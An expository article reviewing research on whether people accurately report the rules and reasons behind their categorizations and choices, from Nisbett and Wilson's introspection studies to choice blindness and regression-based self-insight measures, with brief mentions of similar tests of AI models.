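# How reliably people report the rules they used to classify

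## The stated rule, the used rule and the correct rule

Categorization is the sorting of things into kinds. A radiologist sorts X-rays by whether they show a tumor, and a child sorts animals into dogs and cats. To study how people learn to do this, psychologists invent categories, teach them to volunteers through examples and feedback, and record how the volunteers sort new cases. Afterwards they often ask the volunteers what rule they used. Most people can answer, but their answer may not describe what they did. For more than fifty years, researchers studying introspection, expert judgment and category learning have tested whether such answers are accurate.

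### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose an experimenter shows a learner squares from two categories. All the squares in category A are large and dark, and all those in category B are small and light. The learner attends to size and, after a few rounds of feedback, classifies every square correctly. When the experimenter asks for the rule, the learner sincerely answers, "I went by brightness."

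The perfect score does not reveal the mistake. Size and brightness always change together in these squares, so a person who sorts by size and a person who sorts by brightness press the same button on every trial. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish them. The experimenter needs a square such as a large light one, which goes in A if sorted by size and in B if sorted by brightness. Our learner answers A, which contradicts their own account. This square is a conflict item, meaning a test item on which two candidate rules give different answers, so that the response shows which one the person used.

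A single conflict item leaves some doubt, because two other rules also fit the training squares. The learner might call a square A only if it is both large and dark, or might call it A if it has either feature.

| Rule for category A | Large dark (trained) | Small light (trained) | Large light (new) | Small dark (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | A | B | A | B |
| Dark | A | B | B | A |
| Large and dark | A | B | B | B |
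| Large or dark | A | B | A | A |

With two features of two values each, only these four fixed rules fit the training squares, and each gives a different pair of answers for the two new squares. People also guess and waver, so an experimenter has to repeat the test. Someone guessing at random matches the size rule on one pair of new squares a quarter of the time, and on five pairs in a row about once in a thousand. The experimenter also has to withhold feedback, or the learner will pick up a new rule during the test.

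The talk slide *Redundant Relevant Cues* shows the same design with balloons. The training examples fit two rules, "alphas are yellow" and "alphas have been stretched", and how people sort new balloons shows which rule they learned.

### Three comparisons

The example contains three rules that are easy to confuse. The stated rule is what a person says they based their classifications on. The used rule is the rule or process that produced those classifications, and a researcher has to infer it from the person's responses. The correct rule is the one that defines the categories. An experimenter sets it or, in some recent studies, an AI model does.

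Comparing the stated rule with the used rule measures self-knowledge, comparing the used rule with the correct rule measures learning, and comparing the stated rule with the correct rule measures knowledge of the task. The same person can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a learner sorts by size but reports sorting by brightness. If the experimenter defined the categories by size, the learner has learned them perfectly but misdescribed how. If the experimenter defined them by brightness, the same button presses and the same report earn a perfect score for knowledge of the task, but the learner has learned the wrong rule. Self-knowledge is equally poor in both cases because the stated rule differs from the used rule.

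Knowledge of the task is often the easiest of the three to score, since both rules are already in words. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which colored grids change according to a hidden rule. They checked whether each rule that people and AI models wrote down captured the designers' idea, fit the examples through some other pattern, or failed to fit them. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the color in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule about picking the second smallest of the rarest color numbers, but still gave the right answer. About 7% of people's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's o3 model working from grids encoded as text. The figure for people is uncertain because the team could not classify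 the rules for roughly 19% of their correct answers. Neither percentage measures self-knowledge, which requires checking whether an answer follows from the stated rule. The team did this for the models, and in over 90% of the cases they examined, the grid a model produced did follow from the rule it had written.

Studies can seem to contradict each other only because they make different comparisons. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* (Kemény, 2014) describes an example from a task in which people see a few cards and guess rain or sunshine, with each card only a probable sign of the weather. One group of researchers compared the strategy people said they had used with the strategy that fitted their guesses, and found that the two matched poorly. Later researchers asked people how strongly each card predicted the weather and how much it mattered, and found that they knew a good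 deal. Both findings can be true because a person can know that a particular card usually means sunshine and still be unable to say how they combined four cards.

But that can't be the whole explanation. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), which reports some of the later experiments, measured people's knowledge of the task and their insight into their own judgments separately, and people did well on both. So the wording of the question matters too, because rating a cue's importance differs from naming a strategy.

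### What a learner may answer

A student's thesis describes an experiment similar to the one with the squares. Clement (1972), in *Evidence for serial learning of multiple cues in concept identification*, showed 92 students slides that varied in four ways: a red or blue background, a circle or a square, vertical or horizontal lines, and a dot at the top or the bottom. Two of these features always varied together and determined the category, and the other two were irrelevant. The students pressed a button for "alpha" or "beta" until they got fifteen right in a row, then wrote down when each button was correct. Clement then gave them slides with only one feature, such as a circle, and told them to sort these by the same system. They could press a third button for slides they were unsure of or that could go either way.

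These slides show whether one feature alone is enough to settle the answer, so they can identify a person who has learned both features. A conflict item would show only which feature the person follows when the two point to different answers.

The written answers and the sorting agreed for 84 of the 92 students: 49 wrote one feature and sorted by one, and 35 wrote two and sorted by two. Six students wrote one feature but sorted by two, and two did the reverse. If the two measures were unrelated, they would have agreed for about 47 students by chance. This is good evidence that the reports were accurate, with two reservations. The instructions had named and shown all four features beforehand, so the students already had words for them. Clement's comparison also checks only how many features a student wrote and used, not which ones, so a student who wrote "color" and sorted by shape would count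 as agreeing, which is the mistake in the story of the squares.

A researcher may get four kinds of report, one of which is accurate. Clement's six students gave incomplete reports, which named something that guided their sorting but left out something else that also did. Hislop (1970), in *Cue-sampling Strategies and the Role of Verbal Hypotheses in Concept Identification*, found that how hard the items were to describe affected whether people's rules fully specified the cues they sorted by.

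Some learners report no rule, saying that they don't know or that the answer just felt right. A researcher can press them for one. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* invites learners who found no perfect rule to give the best one they came up with. This wording probably leads some learners to state a rule when they otherwise wouldn't, and some of those reports will be wrong.

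In the remaining case, a learner sorts by size but sincerely says "brightness". Psychologists call it confabulation when people who lack access to the real cause of their judgment make up an explanation to fit it. *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) describes how this can happen. People lack full access to the reasons behind their judgments, a thesis that goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977). People therefore give reasons that come easily to mind and agree with their own and their culture's theories, without noticing that these reasons are incomplete or wrong.

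An experimenter can tell an incomplete report from a wrong one by changing one feature of the squares at a time. Suppose a learner calls a square A only if it is large and dark, but says "I went by size". This learner's answer to a large light square will contradict the report, as will the answer of a learner who sorted by size but said "brightness". If the experimenter keeps the squares dark and changes only their size, the first learner's answers change, so size did play a part and the report was incomplete. Changing only the brightness does not affect the second learner's answers, so that report was wrong.

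A mismatch doesn't establish confabulation, either. The person may have misread the question, answered carelessly, or changed their rule along the way. Clement had half of the students stop and state their solution as soon as they thought they had one. Only 5 of these 46 named both features then, but 19 did by the end of the run. A rule that was accurate when a student first wrote it down could be incomplete a dozen slides later.

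### Accurate reports without introspection

People can also report their own rule correctly without having observed it. In Wilson and Dunn's account, introspection gives access to some current thoughts and feelings, and people work out the rest by building a coherent story around them. If the story matches the hidden process, the report is accurate, but it is still an inference of the kind an observer might have made.

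Researchers test whether learners' reports draw on information that only the learners have by using an observer control, a comparison group who explain the learners' judgments. If the observers name the used rule as often as the learners do, the learners' accuracy is no evidence that they drew on such information.

The squares suit such a test because someone who watches the learner sort large dark squares from small light ones can only guess whether the rule is size or brightness, perhaps helped by a sense of which feature is more striking. Learners who reliably reported their rule more accurately than such an observer would be drawing on private information, even if it were only a memory of what they had been looking at. Once the learner has called a large light square A, however, anyone can infer the rule from that answer, including the learner. Clement avoided this problem by asking for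 the written rule before showing the single-feature slides, but students who had just written "circle means alpha" may have sorted the later slides to agree with that sentence.

### Categories that are easy or hard to put into words

Every rule so far has fitted into a few words. Many experiments on category learning depend on a contrast between categories with such rules and categories whose rules can't be put so briefly. Ashby and Crossley (2010), in *Interactions between Declarative and Procedural-Learning Categorization Systems*, explain the contrast with round patches of dark and light stripes that vary in width and tilt.

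In a rule-based category, a person can find the rule by explicit reasoning, and the best rule is usually easy to say, such as "Thin stripes are A, thick stripes are B." In an information-integration category, a person reaches the highest accuracy only by combining two or more features before deciding, in a way that is hard or impossible to describe. Ashby and Crossley's example measures the fineness of the stripes (*x*) and their tilt (*y*) on scales from 0 to 100, and assigns a patch to A whenever *x* < *y*. This rule is short in symbols but hard to put into words, because the learner sees stripes and no numbers, and ordinary language has no phrase for a tilt that is greater than a width. In physical units, the learner would have to subtract 0.25 from the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, multiply the result by about 0.47, and answer A if the tilt in radians is greater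 than that.

People learn such categories anyway, given steady feedback. Ashby and Crossley trained 22 students on this one for 1,200 trials over two days, then fitted several kinds of boundary to each student's last hundred answers. A boundary that combined the two features best described the answers of 16 students. A simpler rule fit the other six best, although a rule on one feature alone could reach only 74% correct.

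The labels "rule-based" and "information-integration" describe the correct rule, which may differ from the rule a given person used. In *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*, learners relied mostly on rules about one or two separate features even when the categories called for integration. A student in Ashby and Crossley's experiment who says "thin stripes are B" may therefore be accurately reporting a mediocre rule, or poorly reporting a good one that can't be put into words. The score helps a little, since a student who scores well above 74% must be doing more than following the stated rule. Otherwise, the researcher has to compare the stated rule with the one the student used.

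The used rule is an estimate, and sometimes a bad one, so a person's stated rule may be accurate even when it disagrees with the estimate. Edmunds et al. simulated learners whose strategy they knew and ran the standard boundary-fitting analysis on the results. In one simulation, the analysis classified over a third of the learners who joined two features with an "and" as learners who integrated the features. In another, it made the opposite mistake with nearly all of the learners who did integrate them.

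### The same question about AI systems

Researchers who want people to understand an AI system now run similar experiments, in which the correct rule is the one the model follows. They show people examples of the model's behavior and then test what those people learned. Some experiments ask for predictions, as in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), where people watch a robot in sample settings and then predict its behavior in new ones. Others ask people to put what they learned into words, as in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), where people look at images that represent an AI's concept and then name the concept.

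In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict a simulated AI and to describe the pattern it followed. Some people predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern. The researchers scored the descriptions against the AI's rule, so they measured knowledge of the task. Those people may have been following the pattern they described, or they may have picked up the AI's pattern without being able to name it.

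## Experiments in which the researcher knows the real cause

With the squares, a researcher has to infer a person's rule from their answers. Social psychologists have more often controlled the cause themselves, by changing one detail of a situation for some people but not others and comparing what the two groups do. If people were assigned to the groups at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from that detail. The researcher can then ask people why they acted as they did and see whether they mention it.

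Nisbett and Schachter (1966) gave participants electric shocks that grew steadily stronger. Some participants first took a dummy pill that the experimenter said would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which people usually feel when they get shocks. These participants accepted four times as much current as others who could attribute such feelings only to the shocks. When the experimenter asked why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the person had built radios at 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks. Only 3 of the 12 in the pill group said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

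In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered this result with many similar ones and added their own experiments. They pointed out that even if the psychologists' theory about blaming the pill was wrong, something in the story about the pill still made the difference, and most participants did not mention it.

They drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot say accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, a choice or another response that depends on inference. Second, when people try to explain such a response, they may apply a theory they already held about its causes rather than consult a memory of their mental processes. Third, when a report is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case, not because the person observed the process. The third conclusion is the strongest, and no number of wrong reports could establish it.

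Nisbett and Wilson also describe when people should correctly report the cause of their response. The real cause has to come to mind and seem plausible, and there should be few other plausible causes that had no effect. For example, if a stranger walks up to you, hits you and walks away, you will know why you dislike him. Accurate reports therefore do not refute their thesis.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, complained that nothing could refute the thesis. Wrong reports support it, and so do correct ones if researchers can decide afterwards that the real cause was a plausible one. MacCoun (1983), in a master's thesis reviewing the early debate, *In Search of Introspection*, thought researchers could solve this problem by setting their definitions before they collected the reports. Nisbett had already done something close to that with Nancy Bellows,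 in an experiment described below.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the most famous of the experiments, Nisbett and Wilson laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings on a table in a shop. Pretending to run a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which pair was of the best quality, and why. They had originally hoped to influence people with smells, which didn't work, and found by accident that the position of the stockings affected their choices.

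Wilson and Nisbett published a fuller account in 1978. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that in this account 12% of the passersby chose the leftmost pair, 17% the next, 31% the next and 40% the rightmost. For 52 people, that comes to 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. If position made no difference, a spread this uneven would occur between one and two times in a hundred. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

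To avoid looking foolish, some participants may have denied that position affected their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. It is also somewhat unclear what "position" stands for. Nakajima and colleagues mention one replication with mixed results and another, with athletic socks, in which people favored the right only when they were short of time. An American study of supermarket shelves found that shoppers favored the middle. In a Japanese cafeteria, Nakajima and colleagues found that customers took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left-hand one. The preferred side can depend on which hand people reach with. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and other colleagues controlled which hand people used to pick goods off a shelf by strapping a blood-pressure cuff to one arm. People using their right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row,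 and people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) develops an argument, credited to Smith and Miller, that asking about position was the wrong question. The shoppers examined the stockings one at a time from left to right. If each of them followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one," they would end up choosing the rightmost pair, because the pairs were identical. Position would then affect only the order in which the shoppers looked at the stockings, and they would be right to say that their choice depended on quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who sees four apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

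Under a strict version of this rule, everyone would choose the last pair, but 31 of the 52 shoppers chose another. The results fit better with a looser version, in which a shopper keeps a favorite, compares each new pair with it and, because the two are the same, has an equal chance of keeping it or switching. The last pair would end up as the favorite half the time, the third pair a quarter of the time and each of the first two an eighth of the time. Among 52 shoppers, that would give about 26 choices for the last pair, 13 for the third and 6 or 7 for each of the others, which is not far from the actual 21, 16, 9 and 6. Other processes would also fit such small numbers, but a lopsided result can occur without any special pull towards the right.

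If shoppers did choose this way, "I took the best one" accurately describes the rule they used and is wrong only about the stockings. A shopper who praised the knit of the chosen pair is harder to defend, since all four pairs had the same knit. That shopper may have thought they saw a difference while comparing, or may have come up with the knit when the interviewer asked. A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks wondered why nobody reported the left-to-right comparison if that was how people decided, and suggested that the experiment practically encouraged them to make something up. There was no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to the commentators, Shanks and Newell accepted that people may construct what they report after the decision, which leaves open the possibility that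 the shoppers did so. Settling this would require asking the shoppers whether they had compared each pair with the one before, which nobody did.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, continues the dispute. It argues that people introspect the process of deciding, not its causes, so skeptics have tested introspection on the wrong object. It adds that skeptics confuse introspection with other ways of reaching an answer, such as reasoning about oneself or recalling what happened. If this is right, the shoppers' failure to notice the effect of position is little evidence about introspection, but their answers are still no more useful to someone who wants to know why they chose what they did. If introspection cannot supply a learner's stated rule, the learner has to get it from memory or inference, and a researcher has to check it in the same way.

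### Causes in a group and causes in a person

The experiment with identical stockings is unusual because no shopper could have had a good reason for the choice. In most of these experiments, some people did have other reasons, so it is hard to tell whose explanation was wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words and then name the first example that came to mind in various categories. One pair, "ocean-moon", was meant to lead students to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. All eight such cues worked, and on average they raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given it, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

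A student who memorized "ocean-moon" and answered "Tide" might explain, "My mother uses Tide." About 20% of students who saw a cue gave the expected word, and about 10% gave it without one. So roughly half of the students who saw the cue and said "Tide" would probably have said it anyway. For them the mother's detergent may be the true explanation, but we cannot tell from the experiment which students they are. Even for the rest, the pair may have worked only because Tide was already a familiar brand. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the stimuli they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that people may have been right to call something else more important.

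They also asked the students directly whether the word pairs had affected them, and about a third said that they probably had. To judge these answers, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had really been influenced. The result was 0 for some words and 244% for one. In that case, more than twice as many students claimed an influence as were estimated to have been influenced, so some of the claims must have been false. These figures are better evidence against the reports than the open answers are, because they do not depend on knowing which students were influenced.

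According to MacCoun, several critics, including Smith and Miller, thought the whole design unfair for a related reason. Each participant saw only one version of the situation. The experimenters could not have detected the influence of a word pair from one person's answer, and had to compare a group that saw it with a group that did not. It seems unreasonable to expect the participant to do better. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is a problem well beyond this literature. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) documented claims in experimental psychology that rest on ordinary group-level analyses but describe only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

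The obvious remedy is to let each person judge many cases in which the detail varies. Nisbett and Ross replied in 1980 that this creates another problem, because people can then watch their own answers change and work out the influence as an outsider would. They added that "life itself has a between design", because we meet an instructor who is either warm or cold, never the same instructor in both versions. A person who has judged only one case may have no evidence about what made the difference, but after thirty cases they have the kind of evidence that anybody could use. The learner in the earlier example who calls a large light square A has evidence of this kind.

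An experiment on problem solving comes closer to establishing the cause in each individual. Maier (1931) hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People soon found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord, and each time Maier asked for a different one. Most did not think of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum on their own. After several minutes, Maier, who had been walking around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. People typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds.

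Most people could not find this solution alone, and those who found it did so right after the hint, so the hint probably helped nearly all of them. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees across a river. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

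Even that third may have been guessing. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, didn't help. When he showed it to some people before the useful hint, all of them credited the useless one and denied that the useful one had played any part. A twirling weight looks more like the solution, and Nisbett and Wilson took this result as a sign that people pick the cause that most resembles the effect. They acknowledged that the evidence came from a single kind of problem, a spatial one, which people may find especially hard to describe.

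Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the professor's image of monkeys may have occurred, and may even have helped, but they held that it was a product of thinking and not the process that led to the solution. They allowed that people have good access to such products, along with their sensations, plans and focus of attention. Smith and Miller objected, in MacCoun's summary, that the distinction lets a skeptic classify any accurate report as one about a product and any inaccurate one as a failure to report the process. The distinction matters less in category learning. "I was looking at the size" may be a report of attention, which is a product on this account, but if it is true, the researcher still learns most of what they want to know about the rule the person used.

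People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The students rated the emotional impact almost the same with and without it, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall or while the projector was out of focus. Neither disturbance detectably affected their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the same of the poor focus, a result Nisbett and Wilson called the only case of reasonably good accuracy they had found.

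In the film study, the experimenter apologized for the conditions and then asked people to mark which of their ratings the noise or the blur had affected. The apology may have prompted some students to report an effect. Researchers call cues that suggest which answer the experimenter expects demand characteristics. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the data did not hold up once these cues were taken into account. The objection works well for the novel and the film, where people agreed that a factor mattered when it hadn't, and Nisbett and Wilson had raised it themselves. It works less well for the stockings, where the interviewer's question about position suggested the right answer and people still rejected it.

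### Participants and observers

If people explain themselves using common theories, someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with the file of a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five things: whether the file described her as physically attractive, whether it described her academic credentials as superb, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it mentioned that she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. The participants, all women, read the file and judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic and flexible she would be with clients, and how intelligent she was. They then rated how much each of the five things had influenced each judgment.

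A second group, the observer control, read no file and answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew that person was quite attractive.

For each judgment, the researchers calculated the real effect of each factor by comparing participants whose file included it with those whose file did not. They correlated these effects with participants' average reports, as Nisbett and Wilson describe. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

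| Judgment | Participants' reports with real effects | Participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |

The researchers had expected participants to report accurately what influenced their judgments of intelligence, because everyone knows roughly what should count as a sign of it, and to do badly on the other judgments. This prediction was correct, which partly answers the charge that the thesis cannot be proven wrong. The observers did as well as the participants on intelligence, with a correlation of .98 between their predictions and the real effects, and about as poorly on the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories. They proposed that psychologists speak of awareness only when a person's report is more accurate than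 that of an observer given a general description of the situation.

Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so the low ones are very imprecise, and the difference between −.31 and .14 is nearly meaningless. The match between participants and observers on intelligence also cannot show that participants lacked private knowledge about themselves. Observers reached .98, which left participants almost no room to do better, however much they knew.

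Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data, this time comparing each woman's ratings with her own reports. Women who said an item had influenced them tended to have rated the applicant above average when that item was in the file. MacCoun describes these correlations as small but significant. Smith and Miller saw them as clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

The two analyses can both be correct because Nisbett and Bellows asked whether people know which factors matter, while Smith and Miller asked whether people who were more affected report more influence. Suppose that every participant underrates how much expecting to meet the applicant made her like the applicant more, but that the women it affected most still report the most influence. The average report would then be too low and the five factors would be ranked in the wrong order, but the reports would still reflect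 how the women differ from one another.

Knowledge of this second kind may not come from access to a mental process. Each woman gave her ratings before her reports, so if she had just rated the applicant as very likable and remembered that the applicant was attractive, she might infer that looks had affected her rating. An observer who could see her ratings might infer the same, but the observers in this experiment saw none. White (1980) looked for a trace of the original judgment by comparing people who reported right after judging with people who reported a week later. According to MacCoun, those who reported immediately were more accurate on three of the five traits, but the advantage disappeared when White averaged over everyone, as Nisbett and Bellows had done. The delayed group had the same general theories to draw on, so something from the time of the judgment must have helped the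 immediate group.

When observers are asked how an attractive applicant would affect them, they may imagine the situation and consult their own reaction. If they do, their agreement with the participants does not show that both groups used a cultural theory. Adair and Spinner considered the test confounded. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, also thought it extremely hard to disentangle what goes into the two groups' reports, and they describe how this line of research stopped. It has since resumed with studies of choices involving several features, in which people have been better than observers at naming what mattered to them.

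### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and their colleagues published an experiment designed to compare made-up reasons with genuine ones. People looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter immediately asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs using hidden duplicate cards, so people were looking at the face they had rejected while they explained why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, counting what they said both at the time and in an interview afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

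In these experiments, the researcher knows which face a person chose on each trial, and so knows when the person is explaining a choice they did not make. The researcher does not have to infer a cause from a group average.

To collect more explanations, Johansson and colleagues had 80 people judge 15 pairs of faces, giving them four seconds for each. Each person explained six choices, three of which followed a swap. People detected 66 of the 240 swaps (27.5%). After excluding these and some spoiled recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They compared the two sets by counting many kinds of words and by using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that places texts near each other when they use words in similar ways, and found very few differences. In 2005, people who rated explanations without knowing which followed a swap had also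 found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

The explanations are fluent and fairly specific. After a real choice, one person praised a woman's eyes, which looked as if they wanted to explore everything. After a swap, another said the woman looked very kind and reminded them of a good friend. A listener could not tell from how these people spoke which of them had chosen the face they were describing.

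The comparison does not establish that explanations of real choices are as made up as explanations of swapped ones, because true and false explanations can sound alike. Someone who describes what is attractive about a photograph may well give their real reason if they chose that photograph and miss it if the photograph was swapped, and the wording will be similar in both cases. The experiment has no independent measure of why people preferred the faces they chose, so nobody knows how many of the 228 explanations were accurate.

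An explanation given after a swap can still be partly true. Someone who says "I like big eyes" may have chosen the original face for its big eyes too. The clearest errors are explanations that cite a feature only the swapped-in face has. The conditions also made swaps easy to miss, because the researchers picked pairs of intermediate similarity and people had little at stake in any single face. People notice more swaps when an interviewer first helps them recall the choice in detail.

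The same group has also tried swaps with opinions, which are closer to stated rules than a taste in faces is. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral principles and current moral issues, then used a trick with the pages to reverse the meaning of two statements people had already rated. When people went back over their answers with the experimenter, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. Some may have misread a statement or held no firm view. Still, people defended positions that were not theirs even when the statements were general principles. This suggests that in research on categories, learners who state a rule while looking at a record of their own answers may be describing the record, so researchers should ask for the rule before showing the record.

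The most dramatic examples come from patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate because surgeons cut the main bundle of fibers between them to treat severe epilepsy. In a case that Gazzaniga and LeDoux described in the 1970s, an experimenter showed a chicken's claw to the patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When asked to point to matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He immediately explained that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. He had presumably chosen the shovel because of the snow, which his left hemisphere had not seen. The case shows how readily a person can give a reason without access to the real one. But such patients are few, have a long history of epilepsy, and have lost the route by which information normally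 travels between the hemispheres, so the case doesn't show how often people with intact brains do the same.

### How often people are wrong

None of these experiments measures how often people make such errors in ordinary life. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to sample the judgments people usually make, but these researchers looked for situations in which people would fail. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked some stimuli they expected to influence people unnoticed, and others they expected people to wrongly believe had influenced them. Their predictions about which stimuli would have an effect were no more accurate than the participants' reports, so they thought their biased choice of situations had done little harm. The situations were still not typical, because every participant had to assess one factor chosen by the experimenter, often a marginal one such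 as a passage in a novel or a noise in the hall.

They also acknowledged that their studies could not show that people are never able to report accurately. Showing that would require interrupting people mid-judgment, warning them to pay attention and coaching them in observing themselves. Ericsson and Simon later made the timing of a report central to their theory of when to trust it.

The philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks compared the stocking experiment to testing color vision only at dusk, which would make people seem terrible at judging colors. Similarly, people might introspect reliably when they have a reason for what they do, and guess when they have none. A fair test needs a person who has a reason and a researcher who knows it. The philosopher found it hard to see how to arrange this, since it is much easier to design an experiment in which people must be wrong.

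In category-learning experiments, the researcher comes fairly close to knowing the real cause. A learner who has sorted squares correctly for a hundred trials usually has some basis for it, and conflict items, which different rules would sort differently, can reveal that basis. This was true of Clement's students, and most of their reports agreed with their sorting.

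## Stated importance of features compared with fitted weights

In Clement's experiment, each feature either settled the answer or was irrelevant, but someone choosing a home may care a lot about its size, a little about the kitchen and hardly at all about the traffic. This person would probably give a vague answer if asked for a rule, so researchers ask how much each feature mattered and compare the replies with weights they estimate from the person's decisions.

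Because each person judges many cases, the researcher can estimate what influenced that individual and not just a group.

### Fitting weights to one person's judgments

Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, traces the method to Kenneth Hammond, who in 1955 applied the ideas of the psychologist Egon Brunswik to the judgments of clinicians. The researcher describes many cases using the same few features, has one person judge them all, and fits an equation to the judgments. The usual equation is linear:

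judgment = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + error

Each *x* is the value of a feature. Each *b* after the first is a fitted weight, which is how many points the judgment changes when its feature goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The error is the part of the judgment that the equation doesn't explain, such as inconsistency in the person's judgments. Regression chooses the *b* values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

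Suppose a person rates four homes from 0 to 100. In the table, 1 means the home has the feature and 0 means it doesn't.

| Home | Large | Good kitchen | Quiet street | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |

The two large homes average 75 points and the two small ones 35, so size has a weight of 40. The same calculation gives the kitchen a weight of 20 and the street a weight of 10, and the constant *b*₀ is 20. The equation fits perfectly because there are four ratings and four unknowns. Real people are less consistent, so researchers collect dozens or hundreds of judgments from each person.

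The researcher then asks how much each feature mattered. Suppose the person answers 50 for size, 20 for the kitchen and 30 for the street. The correlation between these answers and the fitted weights is .79, even though the person ranked the two less important features in the wrong order. Someone who answered 52, 50 and 49 would get a perfect correlation of 1 despite rating the three features as almost equally important, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall in proportion. Some researchers therefore also measure how far the answers are from the fitted weights. Researchers have since used the same comparison to test what language models report about their own choices.

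### How an accurate person can look inaccurate

In the table, half of the large homes have a good kitchen, and so do half of the small ones. In real homes, the two features tend to go together. If every large home had a good kitchen and every small one a poor kitchen, the regression could show only that the two features together add 60 points. Weights of 40 and 20 would fit as well as weights of 0 and 60. If a few homes broke the pattern, the split would depend on how the person happened to rate those few. The person might correctly say that size mattered twice as much as the kitchen, and that report might still not match the fitted weights.

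*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, used real patient cases, in which the clinical signs were strongly correlated. Separating the importance of such signs takes many judgments, and nurses who have to make too many may get bored and start judging differently. Invented cases avoid these correlations, but they can include combinations of signs that an expert never meets.

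The linear equation also assumes that people judge by adding up features. But someone might care about kitchens only in large homes, giving a large home 90 points if the kitchen is good and 60 if it is poor, and every small home 20. Asked what a good kitchen is worth, this person truthfully answers 30 points. The regression averages over large and small homes and gives the kitchen a weight of 15, so the person's answer seems twice as high as it should be.

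*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes the comparison as two attempts to recover the same process, one by a statistical procedure and one by the person. Either attempt can fail, but researchers usually blame the person for a mismatch. Rakow and colleagues used a formula with seven features to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When they analyzed its predictions with the regression they used for human judges, only five of the features appeared to be used reliably. A person who had used all seven and said so would have appeared to overstate how many they used.

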